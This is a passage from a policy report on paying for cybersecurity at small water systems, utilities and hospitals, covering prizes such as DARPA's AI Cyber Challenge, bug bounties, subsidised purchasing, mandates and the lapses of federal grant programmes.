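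The "Golden Carrot" prize tied payment to sales. In the early 1990s, 24 American electric utilities pooled about $30 million for a refrigerator that used much less electricity than the law allowed and no ozone-depleting chemicals. The utilities expected to gain because they would need fewer power plants. Whirlpool won in 1993, and the utilities paid it for each refrigerator delivered to a customer in their areas. The plan was to sell about 250,000, or $120 in prize money for each. Sales fell short, so Whirlpool never collected the full sum.

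The contract worked as intended for the utilities, which paid only for refrigerators in people's kitchens. Whirlpool still had to persuade customers who could not see the saving in the shop, and the subsidy was small compared with the price of a refrigerator.

The L Prize had a stricter technical test and no such link to sales. Congress created it in 2007, and the Department of Energy offered $10 million for an LED replacement for the ordinary 60-watt bulb. The winning bulb had to use less than 10 watts and last 25,000 hours. Philips submitted 2,000 samples in 2009, and the department tested them for about 18 months before it paid in 2011. When the bulb went on sale in 2012, it cost about $50, compared with the department's first-year goal of $22.

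In 2013 a rival, Cree, brought out a slightly less efficient bulb for about $13. LEDs then spread quickly, mostly in cheaper versions that would not have met the prize's standard. The contest may have shown other companies what was possible, but the winning bulb sold poorly. A prize for defensive AI that judged entries only on detection rates could likewise produce an excellent tool that no small town could afford.

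### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is the most direct test of a prize for defensive AI. It asked teams to build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. The software was open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code. Infrastructure and medical equipment contain a lot of open-source software.

The White House launched the AI Cyber Challenge with up to $20 million in prizes and a promise that the winning code would be "put to use right away", according to ITPro's *'AI Cyber Challenge' shows US gov is already acting*. In March 2024 the health department's research agency, ARPA-H, joined and committed another $20 million for prizes and for moving the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. By that summer the prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA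 (2024), and teams had to agree to release their systems publicly to receive prize money.

The competition paid out most of its prize money before the final. Seven small businesses received $1 million each at the start to help them compete. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The remaining $8.5 million depended on the final, with $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. AI companies also donated credits for using their models.

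For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The systems worked unattended for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). A correct patch earned three to six points and proof that a flaw was real earned one or two, because a patch saves a developer more work. Late answers earned as little as half the points. Systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score, because false alarms waste time. Without this penalty, Theori would have finished second, ahead of Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million more.

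The systems improved a good deal in the year between the two rounds, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

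Some of the improvement had other causes. The teams' AI models got better over that year, and the organisers changed a rule that had held back systems good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions and found that each could deal with about half. They concluded that a team applying such tools reliably could have finished in the top three.

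Reliability explained most of the gap between teams. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept running while others stalled or ran out of disk space. A tool for a plant with no computer staff needs the same reliability.

The contest also showed that repairs are hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents write patches for the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and others changed what the program did. For the two top finalists, about 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. On a water controller, a patch that passes the tests but changes how a pump behaves could be worse than the flaw.

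### What "$152 per task" means

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, and compared it with bug bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The figure covers computing and AI model use for each successful submission of any kind, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and many submissions concerned the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, though this also paid for finding the real flaws and reviewing reports.

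Neither figure includes the engineers' time or the $29.5 million purse. The running cost is more useful to a future user than the development cost, because the public has already paid for development. But the running cost also excludes paying an expert to check the patches, which the evidence above suggests is necessary.

### Who has used the systems since

All seven teams released their code, as the prize required, four of them on the day of the result. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the seven systems in *OSS-CRS* and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud service that the organisers shut down after the final. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 cloud machines. Four teams had since produced a version or a guide for running their system locally.

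Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, wrote software that lets systems like Atlantis run on ordinary machines with a spending limit. Without a limit, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. After moving Atlantis to the new software, they found ten new flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. The competition's judging rule had rewarded speed and accuracy within a generous budget, so no team gained anything by making its system cheap to run or easy to install.

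DARPA and ARPA-H tried to close this gap with another $1.4 million. They announced it as a reward for putting the technology into software that infrastructure relies on, and CyberScoop reported that teams would have to show their tools in use there. In practice, the agencies paid teams for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The other $570,000 went unclaimed.

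Infrastructure operators have been much slower to take part. DARPA introduced the teams to operators and their suppliers, and Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive in spring 2026 that the company had signed "fewer than five" agreements with them. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment. Others trusted their own security staff or could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with the health department on flaws in medical devices, but it had to build a new system. The contest had used source code, and device makers often supply only the compiled program. No small water system or rural electric utility appears among the users the teams described.

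A small town was never likely to use the contest's tools directly, because it doesn't have the source code for its controllers and couldn't apply a patch if it did. The benefit has to come through the manufacturer. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, argues that suppliers build open-source components into their devices, so repairs to those components eventually reach operators who have never heard of the contest. That is probably true for newer equipment. Such repairs do much less for a controller whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and nothing for one that still has its factory password.

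It is also hard to say how much the prize sped up progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find serious software flaws and was not built in response to a prize. Former contestants told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools are far cheaper to run, with Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits suggesting that a company might spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and learn little. The contestants have an interest in saying so, but open code that anyone can adapt is useful to a funder. The prize probably brought automated repair forward and made it public, but the basic ability to find flaws would have arrived soon anyway.

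### A prize for the utilities themselves

The Department of Energy has tried a different kind of contest, in which utilities compete. Its Advanced Cybersecurity Technology (ACT) 1 Prize was open to electric cooperatives, municipal utilities and small investor-owned utilities with limited security resources, and to utilities that serve military bases. Cooperatives and publicly owned utilities serve nearly one in six Americans, according to *New prize supports rural and municipal utilities in strengthening cybersecurity posture*, an announcement from NLR, the national laboratory that administers the contest.

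The prize had three stages, and the Department of Energy's *Advanced Cybersecurity Technology (ACT) 1 Prize* sets out the awards:

| Stage | What the utility did | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Described its resources, its needs and its commitment to improve | Up to 55 of $50,000 |
| Planning | Assessed its systems with expert help and drew up a plan | Up to 30 of $100,000 |
| Implementation | Made progress on the plan | Up to 30 of $50,000 |

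A utility that won every stage of the Department of Energy's ACT Prize would receive $200,000 and 120 to 240 hours of technical help. The total pool was initially $8.96 million, according to the department's *RMUC Program Advanced Cybersecurity Technology (ACT) Prize Series*, and later grew to $11.64 million.

ACT 1 was structured as a prize but worked much like a grant. Its first award recognised need and commitment, which a grant application would also describe, and even its last paid for progress on a plan, whether or not the utility became harder to attack. This design was reasonable because a utility with no security staff cannot finance a year's work in the hope of being paid afterwards. A pure pull payment would therefore have gone to the utilities that needed it least. The hours of expert help may have been worth more than the cash because they directly addressed the lack of staff.

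The application itself was a hurdle. Between the end of August and 29 November 2023, utilities needed to submit a narrative, a letter of support, a profile, a request for technical help, proof that they had attended a webinar, and a report on their service territory, which they had to order two weeks before the deadline. A utility whose general manager also reads the meters may not have the staff time to do all this. At most 55 utilities could win at the first stage, about 2% of the country's roughly 2,900 municipal and cooperative utilities.

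The contest's results are unclear because the Department of Energy's descriptions give the stages and the sums, but not the number of entrants or any measure of whether the winners' security improved. In March 2026, more than two years after entries closed, the department's *Advanced Cybersecurity Technology 1 Prize* listed the status as "Continuation pending administration guidance", because the department was reviewing all its funding. A staged prize depends on contestants believing that the later stages will happen. The pneumococcal vaccine donors dealt with this by committing their money to a fund they could not use for anything else, and a prize for utilities would need the same protection from a change of government.

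ACT 1 has no comparison group either. The department had more qualified applicants than awards, so it could have chosen some winners by lottery and compared them a year later with the applicants who lost the draw. That would have cost little and shown whether the awards made a difference.

A second Department of Energy contest, the Digitizing Utilities Prize, pays developers but involves a utility from the start. In an earlier round, each team had a utility partner, and one track paired a security company with Matanuska Electric Association, a cooperative in Alaska, according to the department's *Energy Department Awards Prizes to Transform the Electric Grid*. The third round chose 13 teams in August 2026 and gave each $75,000 to build tools for uses that include detecting threats, according to the department's *DOE Office of Electricity Announces Prize Winners to Strengthen Grid Reliability*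 (2026). That amount will not pay for a tested product, but a utility partner can tell the team early on if its staff don't have time to read the tool's alerts.

### What a better target would look like

A prize for small operators could include the missing conditions in its requirements. The tool might have to run on one ordinary computer, cost less than a set amount each month, and work at a volunteer plant with only the regular operator using it. If the AI Cyber Challenge had included a class with those limits, the teams would have had a reason to build for them. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that future contests include a separate track with limited resources for small teams and individual developers.

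Part of the purse could also depend on use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $7 million prize paid $3 million for passing the test and $4,000 for each of the first 1,000 plants still using the tool after a year. A company that passed the test but found no customers would collect only the $3 million. Later payments are worth less to the company and are less certain, so the total would have to be larger to attract the same effort. If enough of the purse depended on use, the scheme would become an advance market commitment with a prize attached. The prize would still be useful because the test money would arrive early enough to pay for installers.

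### Bounties for flaws in water and health care

Many hospitals and water systems have no arrangement for outsiders to report a security flaw, let alone be paid for it. In July 2026 the security researcher Joseph Thacker proposed in *Operation Floodlight* that the federal government pay for these reports, starting with health care, water, emergency services, and the state and local suppliers that support them. The government would pay $1,000 to $2,000 for a serious flaw and $2,000 to $5,000 for a critical one. Thacker suggests a pilot of $25 million to $500 million and thinks the model matters more than the amount.

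Under the proposal, a central office, probably at CISA, would check each report, find the owner of the affected system, pass on the warning and track the repair. Thacker expects that finding the owner will often be harder than finding the flaw, and suggests paying people to find owners too. Researchers who followed the rules would have legal protection. The rules would bar them from disrupting operational technology or testing anything that might affect patients or water treatment, and would require them to stop and report if proving the flaw might do harm.

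The legal protection would be the hardest part to arrange. Thacker cites the Defense Department's reporting programme for its contractors as a precedent, but those companies choose to join. Floodlight would cover private systems whose owners had never agreed to testing, and a hospital might reasonably object to strangers probing its network even under good rules.

Checking invalid reports is another cost, and AI has increased it. Chin and colleagues recount that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed them with unconfirmed findings. Suppose that checking a report costs $1,000, a valid one earns $3,000 on average, and one report in ten is valid. Each valid flaw then costs $13,000, and a $25 million pilot would pay for about 1,900 of them. If cheap AI tools doubled the number of invalid reports, the cost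 per valid flaw would rise to $22,000 and the pilot would pay for about 1,100. A small deposit, refunded for valid reports, would discourage careless submissions but might also deter students and newcomers.

The same weakness can appear at hundreds of sites. If 500 towns use one supplier's remote-access product with the same flaw, a bounty of $2,000 per town would cost $1 million for one discovery. The programme should pay in full once for each flaw in a product, then have the supplier or CISA find the other affected sites. Bounties are also a poor way to find controllers exposed to the internet, since a routine scan can list them.

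Thacker treats money for repairs as optional, but for small operators it should probably come first. A city hospital has someone to act on a report, while a town with a part-time operator is left with a description of a weakness it has no means of fixing. A funder could pay the researcher once the finding is verified and set aside a separate sum, perhaps several times the bounty, for a technician to visit. This would be fairer than holding back half of each reward until the repair is made, which would punish researchers for delays they do not control.

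## Public procurement and subsidised purchases

A government can also buy protection for small operators, or help them buy it. Most of the public money that small operators receive for security already comes this way. The arrangements differ in who pays, who chooses the product and who loses if it goes badly:

| Form | Who pays | Who chooses the product | Who carries the main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
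| Government as first customer | The government, for its own use | The government | The supplier until the product works, then the government |
| Pooled buying | A state or association, sometimes with member fees | The pool's buyer | The pool, if the tool doesn't suit its members |
| Subsidy or voucher | The funder and the operator share the price | The operator, usually from an approved list | The seller if few operators buy, the operator if it chooses badly |
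| Fixed subscription | The government, at the same fee each year | The government | The government if few people use the product, the supplier if many do |

### The government as first customer

A company that sells an early version of its product to a government gets income, a reference and a chance to find out what doesn't work. Operation Warp Speed bought vaccines this way on a vast scale. The best measurements come from the much smaller research awards that American agencies make to small companies whose products they may later buy.

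Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied such awards at the Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared companies just above and just below the funding cutoff, as Matheny did with diseases around the orphan-drug threshold. A first award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and it also led to more patents and revenue. Follow-up awards of about $1 million did much less. Howell attributes the first award's effect to its paying for a prototype, which young companies struggle to finance any other way.

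To test how tightly a buyer should describe what it wants, the Air Force ran conventional competitions, which specified a technology, alongside open ones, in which companies could propose anything the Air Force might use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. An open award raised a company's chances of later venture capital, and of a later military contract outside the programme, by roughly half or more. A conventional award raised neither, but it did make the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

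This suggests that a funder should begin with many small awards and a loose request, such as "anything that helps a plant with one operator". Companies might propose things an agency would not think of, like a telephone service that talks an operator through disconnecting a forgotten modem. The comparison is imperfect, because the Air Force has a budget to buy an unexpected product and thousands of people who might find a use for it. A small town has neither, so somebody else would have to pay for the product.

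The Defense Department could be that first buyer, because it runs or pays for water systems at many of its bases. Some of these systems use the same old controllers as those in nearby towns. But a base has security staff, and a tool that suits them could overwhelm a town's only operator with alerts. The contract should therefore include a trial at a plant without security staff.

### A fixed fee whatever the use

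England pays for some antibiotics by subscription. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, and a company that sells only a few courses can't recover its costs. In 2022 NHS England, which runs the public health service, began paying Shionogi and Pfizer a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for one antibiotic each, however many patients took it. The contracts can last ten years. In the permanent scheme that followed, fees range from £5 million to £20 million a year, depending on how valuable the health service judges the drug to be.

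There is little sign so far that the fees have produced new antibiotics. Both of the original drugs were already on sale in 2022, so the fees paid for work already done, and a new drug takes a decade or more to develop. At £10 million a year, the fees also come to only £100 million over ten years, far less than a new drug usually costs to develop. England set the amount as its share of a reward that other rich countries would also have to fund, and most have not.

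The closest match in security is emergency help. A town hopes never to call a team that restores hacked controllers, but the team has to exist and stay in practice, which a flat yearly fee would support and a payment for each call would not. However, the calls could all come at once. In a month like July 2026, a supplier with a fixed fee and ten technicians would have to leave most of the targeted systems waiting, so the contract would need to set a minimum number of technicians and a maximum response time.

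A flat fee works badly for monitoring because each additional customer costs money to serve. Suppose the government pays the detector company from the earlier examples $4 million a year to protect any utility that asks, and each utility costs $1,200 a year to serve. The company keeps $1.6 million if it serves 2,000 utilities and $3.4 million if it serves 500, so it has an incentive to discourage utilities from signing up. A fee of $1.6 million plus $1,200 per utility removes that incentive, and raising the per-utility payment to $1,300 gives the company a reason to recruit more.

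### Solar subsidies

Energy policy has the best evidence that paying buyers can change what producers do. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed, high price for 20 years, an arrangement called a feed-in tariff. Electricity customers covered the extra cost through their bills. Households chose their own panels and earned money only for electricity that reached the grid, so a household with a broken panel earned nothing. Other countries paid part of the purchase price of the panels instead.

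Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Subsidies may have caused some of that fall, but lower prices also increased sales, so cause and effect are hard to separate. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) models competing manufacturers that decide how much to invest in cutting their costs. It estimates that, before counting any effect on innovation, subsidies increased solar adoption worldwide by 49% between 2010 and 2015 and brought the public more than $15 billion in benefits, such as cleaner air. Counting the innovation caused by the subsidies raises the estimated benefits by at least 22%.

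These results are simulations, so they depend on how well the model describes manufacturers' choices. If they are right, most of the gain came from putting more panels on roofs, and cheaper production added a smaller amount. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern from security subsidies. A funder who buys existing tools for small operators should therefore judge the programme mainly by how many more operators gain protection, and treat any new product as a bonus.

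Gerarden also found that one country's subsidy increased adoption in others, because manufacturers sold the improved solar panels worldwide. If Minnesota paid for a better detector, Iowa's utilities could buy it too. A state that counts only its own benefit will therefore spend too little on development, which is a reason for national funding.

The comparison with solar is limited because larger factories can make standard panels more cheaply, while much of the cost of protecting a water plant is labour at the plant, which falls much less with volume. Solar output is also easy to check on an electricity meter, but few operators can tell whether a security tool works. A funder could still copy the feed-in tariff's payment rule by paying each month only while the tool is running and reporting.

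### Vouchers for schools and hospitals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is running a three-year pilot that helps American schools and libraries buy security products. The money comes from the Universal Service Fund. Telephone companies pay into the fund and mostly pass the cost on to their customers. A school seeks bids for items on an approved list, such as firewalls and network monitoring, and the programme pays between 20% and 90% of the price, with the highest rates for poor districts. A school's budget under the pilot depends on how many students it has, with a minimum of $15,000 a year so that the smallest schools can buy something useful.

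Applicants asked for $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the pilot's $200 million budget, and the FCC chose 707 of 2,734 applicants. The requests overstate what schools would buy with their own money, because applying for a subsidy takes only the time to fill in a form. But they do suggest that price keeps many schools from buying protection they already want. The roughly 2,000 rejected applicants would make a natural comparison group if the FCC tracked their security as well.

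The European Commission's January 2025 action plan for health care took a looser approach, proposing that member states offer security vouchers to small and medium-sized hospitals and other care providers. Each country would decide how much to offer and on what terms, so a clinic's chance of help would depend on where it is, and there would be no single total of requests to compare with the funds. The FCC's pilot has one budget and one set of rules, which makes it easier to evaluate, but European countries can fit vouchers to their own health systems.

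Both schemes leave the choice of product to the buyer. A large school district can compare bids, but a clinic with no security staff has trouble telling good tools from bad, so the approved list is its main protection. If the list is short and strict, giving out vouchers is much like the state buying the product itself.

### Pooled buying in Tennessee

Tennessee is an example of a state buying for many small organisations at once. The money came from the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, created in 2021, which requires states to direct 80% of their grants to local governments. States may provide this share as cash or as services. Tennessee's chief information officer, Darby (2026), told a House subcommittee that the state received about $21 million over four grant cycles and kept only 5% for administration.

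The state used that money to put monitoring software on 89,684 computers and train 21,236 local employees. The $21 million works out to $234 per computer, but the software cost less than that because the grants also paid for the training, firewalls and outside help for places with no computer staff. Several of the local governments had no monitoring beforehand, so the grants cannot have displaced much existing spending there.

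The state also reports that security "maturity" rose by 19.2% among organisations that took part for three years. They scored themselves from 1 to 7, and their average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 to 4.05, roughly from having a written policy to having some written procedures. The results cover 208 organisations, probably the keenest of the more than 1,500 the state had contacted, and there was no comparison group. This is weak evidence that the organisations became harder to break into.

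Pooling suits small operators because the state compares products, negotiates and handles the paperwork. But the software protects office computers, and a pump controller usually can't run it. Darby asked Congress to extend the programme to operational technology and AI systems. Pooling also makes operators dependent on one product. A state could reduce that risk by choosing two suppliers, although it would lose part of the volume discount.

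*Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a national pool that has recently shrunk, provided free monitoring and advice to 18,000 state and local organisations, including public hospitals and utilities, until the federal government withdrew part of its funding. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* notes that governments may use their grants to pay for membership. In effect, towns now buy a formerly free service with money from another federal programme, which has had no new money since its original four years.

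### Federal money as of December 2026

Congress first authorises a federal security programme, which gives it legal permission to exist, and then appropriates money for it. Several of the sums that politicians announce are only authorisations.

The 2021 infrastructure law did both for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, providing $1 billion over four years for it and a smaller tribal programme. That included $200 million in 2022 and $400 million in 2023, according to CISA's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. By the time of a 2025 U.S. House hearing, $838 million had been allocated, according to the hearing. States had to cover 10% of a project's cost in the first year, rising to 40% in the fourth, unless they obtained a waiver. At 40%, a town buying $10,000 of monitoring would pay $4,000, or nearly 3% of the average small water system's revenue.

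In November 2025 the House passed a bill to extend the programme to 2033. The bill would cover operational technology and AI systems, and would pay 60% of the cost for a single applicant and 70% for a group, which favours joint applications (Dowdall and Conover, 2025, *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*). It provides no funding itself. A rival Senate bill, *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would have renewed the grants for fiscal 2026 only. The House bill stalled in the Senate, and in June 2026 state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year.

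Small electric utilities have a separate programme at the Department of Energy, which also pays for the ACT prizes. The 2021 law gave it $250 million over five years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Act* (H.R. 7266, 2026) would authorise the same sum for 2027 to 2031. That is $50 million a year, or about $17,000 for each of the roughly 2,900 municipal and cooperative utilities. The department would give priority to utilities with few security resources and to those most important to the national grid or defence, though the latter may be larger. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026.

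Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a separate bill on 7 August 2026, days after the attacks. The *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would authorise $300 million a year for drinking water and another $300 million for wastewater, from 2027 to 2032. States would have to put the neediest systems first. If the 40,000 small systems split all the drinking water money equally, each would receive $7,500 a year, less than the $10,000 that monitoring costs in the earlier example. The senators want to send the money through existing state water funds, which mostly make loans, so much of the benefit to small systems would depend on whether they had to repay it. The Senate referred the bill to committee.

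President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programmes had money that could go to applicants developing advanced AI for finding software flaws. It also directed CISA to make security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities".

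The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear who would pay for the extra tools and services. The grant review, due on 2 July, could at most redirect money that Congress had already provided. It covered finding software flaws but not installing the fixes.

| Programme or proposal | Beneficiaries | Money | Status |
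|---|---|---|---|
| State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | State and local governments | $1 billion over four years | No new money since the original four years |
| H.R. 7266 | Small electric utilities | $250 million for 2027–2031, authorisation only | Approved by a House subcommittee, February 2026 |
| Water Cyber Shield Act | Drinking water and wastewater systems | $600 million a year for 2027–2032, authorisation only | Referred to a Senate committee, August 2026 |
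| Executive Order 14409 grant review | Developers of AI that finds software flaws | None of its own | Due 2 July 2026 |

### Who is left out

On 31 August 2026, a month after the FBI's warning, the EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather. All the money went to midsize and large systems, because the programme accepts only those serving 10,000 people or more. That rules out more than 90% of community water systems, including Braham and Maple Plain. There is some logic to the size limit, since large systems serve most of the population, but these systems can also better afford to protect themselves.

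The equivalent help for small systems is less certain to continue. An EPA technology grant for small and disadvantaged systems was due to expire in fiscal 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Cisneros' *Rep. Cisneros Introduces Legislation to Reauthorize Water Resilience and Cybersecurity Funding* (2026). A Senate committee has approved a wider water bill that would add cybersecurity to several EPA programmes for the first time, one of them at $25 million a year, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). The bill would also renew the programme for midsize and large systems, which the main trade body, the American Water Works Association, had made a priority (AWWA, 2026).

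The state and local grants cover computer systems that governments own or that others run for them, so a community bank or a private rural hospital usually gets nothing. Electric cooperatives qualify for the Department of Energy's programme, but water cooperatives do not.

Requiring an application favours places that have the staff to write one, as with the ACT 1 Prize. New York announced grants for water security in August 2026. Fisher and Needelman (2026), in *State to grant $5.4 M to 150 NY municipalities*, counted $5.4 million for 151 municipalities, of which about $4 million went to the two suburban counties of Long Island. A spokesperson for the governor said there was "no specific reason" except good applications, which is probably true. Tennessee's approach of contacting every local government and offering the same service takes more work centrally but much less from each town.

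### Mandates

A government can also create demand by requiring operators to protect themselves. An operator will buy a tool if

*b* + *q* × *f* > *p* − *g*

where *b* is the value the operator puts on the protection, *q* is the chance that an inspector catches it without any, *f* is the fine, *p* is the price and *g* is the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town values monitoring at $3,000 a year and the price is $10,000. A 60% grant lowers the price to $4,000, and the town still doesn't buy. A mandate with a 5% chance of inspection and a $25,000 fine adds only $1,250 to the left side, so it fails on its own too. With both, the town compares $4,250 with $4,000 and buys.

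This arithmetic is why New York paired its rules with money. In March 2026 the state announced what it called the first cybersecurity standards in the country for drinking water and wastewater systems. Its grants pay for assessments, improvements and technical help in meeting the standards. Heyward (2026), in *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks*, gives a larger total than Fisher and Needelman, more than $9 million for 153 projects. The average is about $59,000 per project on Heyward's total and about $36,000 on theirs. Either amount would pay for an assessment and some repairs, but not for many years of monitoring.

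New York's draft drinking water rules covered systems that serve more than 3,300 people, the same threshold as the federal assessment requirement. Small towns below it would have no new obligation, so sellers would gain no new customers among them. Extending the rules to these towns without a large grant would mostly produce violations.

A mandate helps developers by making the market larger and more predictable. If rules and grants together brought 4,000 utilities into the market for the hypothetical detector instead of 2,000, its expected return would double to about $6 million, which equals the cost of development. But a mandate can also reward the wrong product, because an operator that buys only to satisfy an inspector wants the cheapest tool that passes. A weak standard would fill the market with such tools.

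The states that sued over the EPA's 2023 inspection plan objected that the agency lacked explicit authority (Water Online, 2026). The Water Cyber Shield Act would supply that authority. The EPA would set baseline standards, with the option of easier ones for smaller or less risky systems, and inspectors would visit a sample of systems each year. The sponsor's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says that the bill "is not an unfunded mandate". This is true only if Congress later appropriates the money, because the standards would be permanent law but Congress would decide on the funding every year.

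### Standards that the industry helps to write

Water utilities accept the idea of minimum requirements but want a large part in writing them. In August, AWWA (2026) asked Congress to renew the state and local grants and to create an independent, nongovernmental organisation that would develop the requirements under EPA oversight. The electricity industry has a similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit drafts reliability standards and a federal commission approves and enforces them.

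The argument for it is mainly practical. People who run treatment plants know which controllers can't take an update and what a town of 500 can manage, and a rule that doesn't account for this could interrupt the water supply or be ignored. Utilities may also be less likely to sue over rules they helped write, which matters after 2023. A specialist body could probably revise detailed standards faster than a federal agency.

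The objection is that an industry has an interest in rules that cost little to follow. Large utilities also have the most staff to send to committees, so a body meant to represent everyone could write standards that suit large plants. The Water Cyber Shield Act leaves the decision to the EPA but requires an advisory committee with members from water systems of various sizes. The committee would also include a company that sells security services to water systems, and that company would be advising on rules that create demand for its own product. Its technical knowledge is useful, but the EPA should get independent advice on any requirement that only a few products can meet.

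A milder form of mandate attaches conditions to money that governments already spend. Leiserson (2026), in the memo *Last Mile Cybersecurity*, reviewed five large federal spending laws since 2020 and found that they rarely required recipients to consider security. Leiserson proposes, among other measures, that recipients spend at least 10% of their federally funded technology budget on security. This would need no new appropriation or risk assessment, although some projects would spend more than they need. CrowdStrike, a large seller of security software, funded the research.

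For a small water system, the rule would produce one small payment. A plant upgrade that included $100,000 of computers and controllers would set aside $10,000, enough for one year of monitoring in the earlier example. Leiserson recognises this difficulty and suggests that operators show how they will pay for security over a project's whole life. A city can do that for a railway, but a town of 500 would probably need a continuing subsidy to do the same.

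### When programmes lapse

Any of these purchases can encourage new products only if companies believe that the buying will continue. The recent history of the state and local grants gives them reason to doubt it:

- The programme's authority expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute.
- In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 but provided no fresh money for grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025).
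- It lapsed again at the end of January, according to MeriTalk's *Partial shutdown aftermath*.
- A law in February extended the authority to 30 September 2026, again without new money, according to OpenGrants' *Cybersecurity grants*.
- On 2 November officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to reauthorise it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

The November elections may change this. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Representative Bennie Thompson, who is likely to chair the House committee in charge of the programme, has promised to extend it and improve support for water systems. Senator Maggie Hassan, in line to lead the equivalent Senate committee, sponsored the one-year renewal. But bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again, and a temporary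 law funds the Department of Homeland Security only until 11 December.

A company can quantify that uncertainty. Suppose that federal grants bring 4,000 utilities to the detector's market and give the company an expected return of about $6 million. If the company thinks there is a 25% chance each year after the first that the grants will end permanently, the expected return falls to about $3.9 million, and it no longer builds the detector. The government would have to offer a much larger subsidy to get the same result from a programme that might end.

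Spain's solar subsidies show the risk of generous schemes that governments cannot sustain. Investors rushed to claim a high feed-in tariff in 2008 and installed several times as many panels as the government had planned for. The government then capped the scheme, and new installations almost stopped the next year. It later cut payments to existing plants, which led investors to sue.

Funding lapses harm operators even if no company changes its plans. Monitoring is a subscription, and Darby told the subcommittee that local governments in Tennessee will lose it if the funding ends. A town would then be without monitoring again, and its staff may have stopped doing the checks that the software replaced.

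The 2021 law avoided part of the problem by appropriating four years of money at once. The House bill would extend the programme's authorisation to 2033, but Congress would still decide the funding each year, so sellers could rely on it less than its end date suggests. States can reduce the effect by using their grants to buy licences for several years, and a contract can include a payment to the supplier if the programme ends early. A funder who can promise only a year or two of money should spend it on lasting improvements, such as removing exposed modems and replacing controllers that no longer get security fixes.

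## Donated tools, free model access and grants to developers

A funder can also pay a developer to build a tool, or persuade companies to offer their existing products free to small operators, rather than reward sales or buy a product. Several programmes announced since the July attacks work this way, and utilities pay nothing to join them.

### Operation Patchlight

*Operation Patchlight* (2025), a national plan from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes $2.4 billion of direct funding over three years, which could come from government, philanthropy and industry. AI companies would donate model use on top of that.

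| Part of the plan | Who would receive it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Securing open-source code | Non-profits that find and patch flaws in it | $100 million in 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 |
| Grants for new tools | Companies and non-profits building AI tools for infrastructure defenders | $1 billion |
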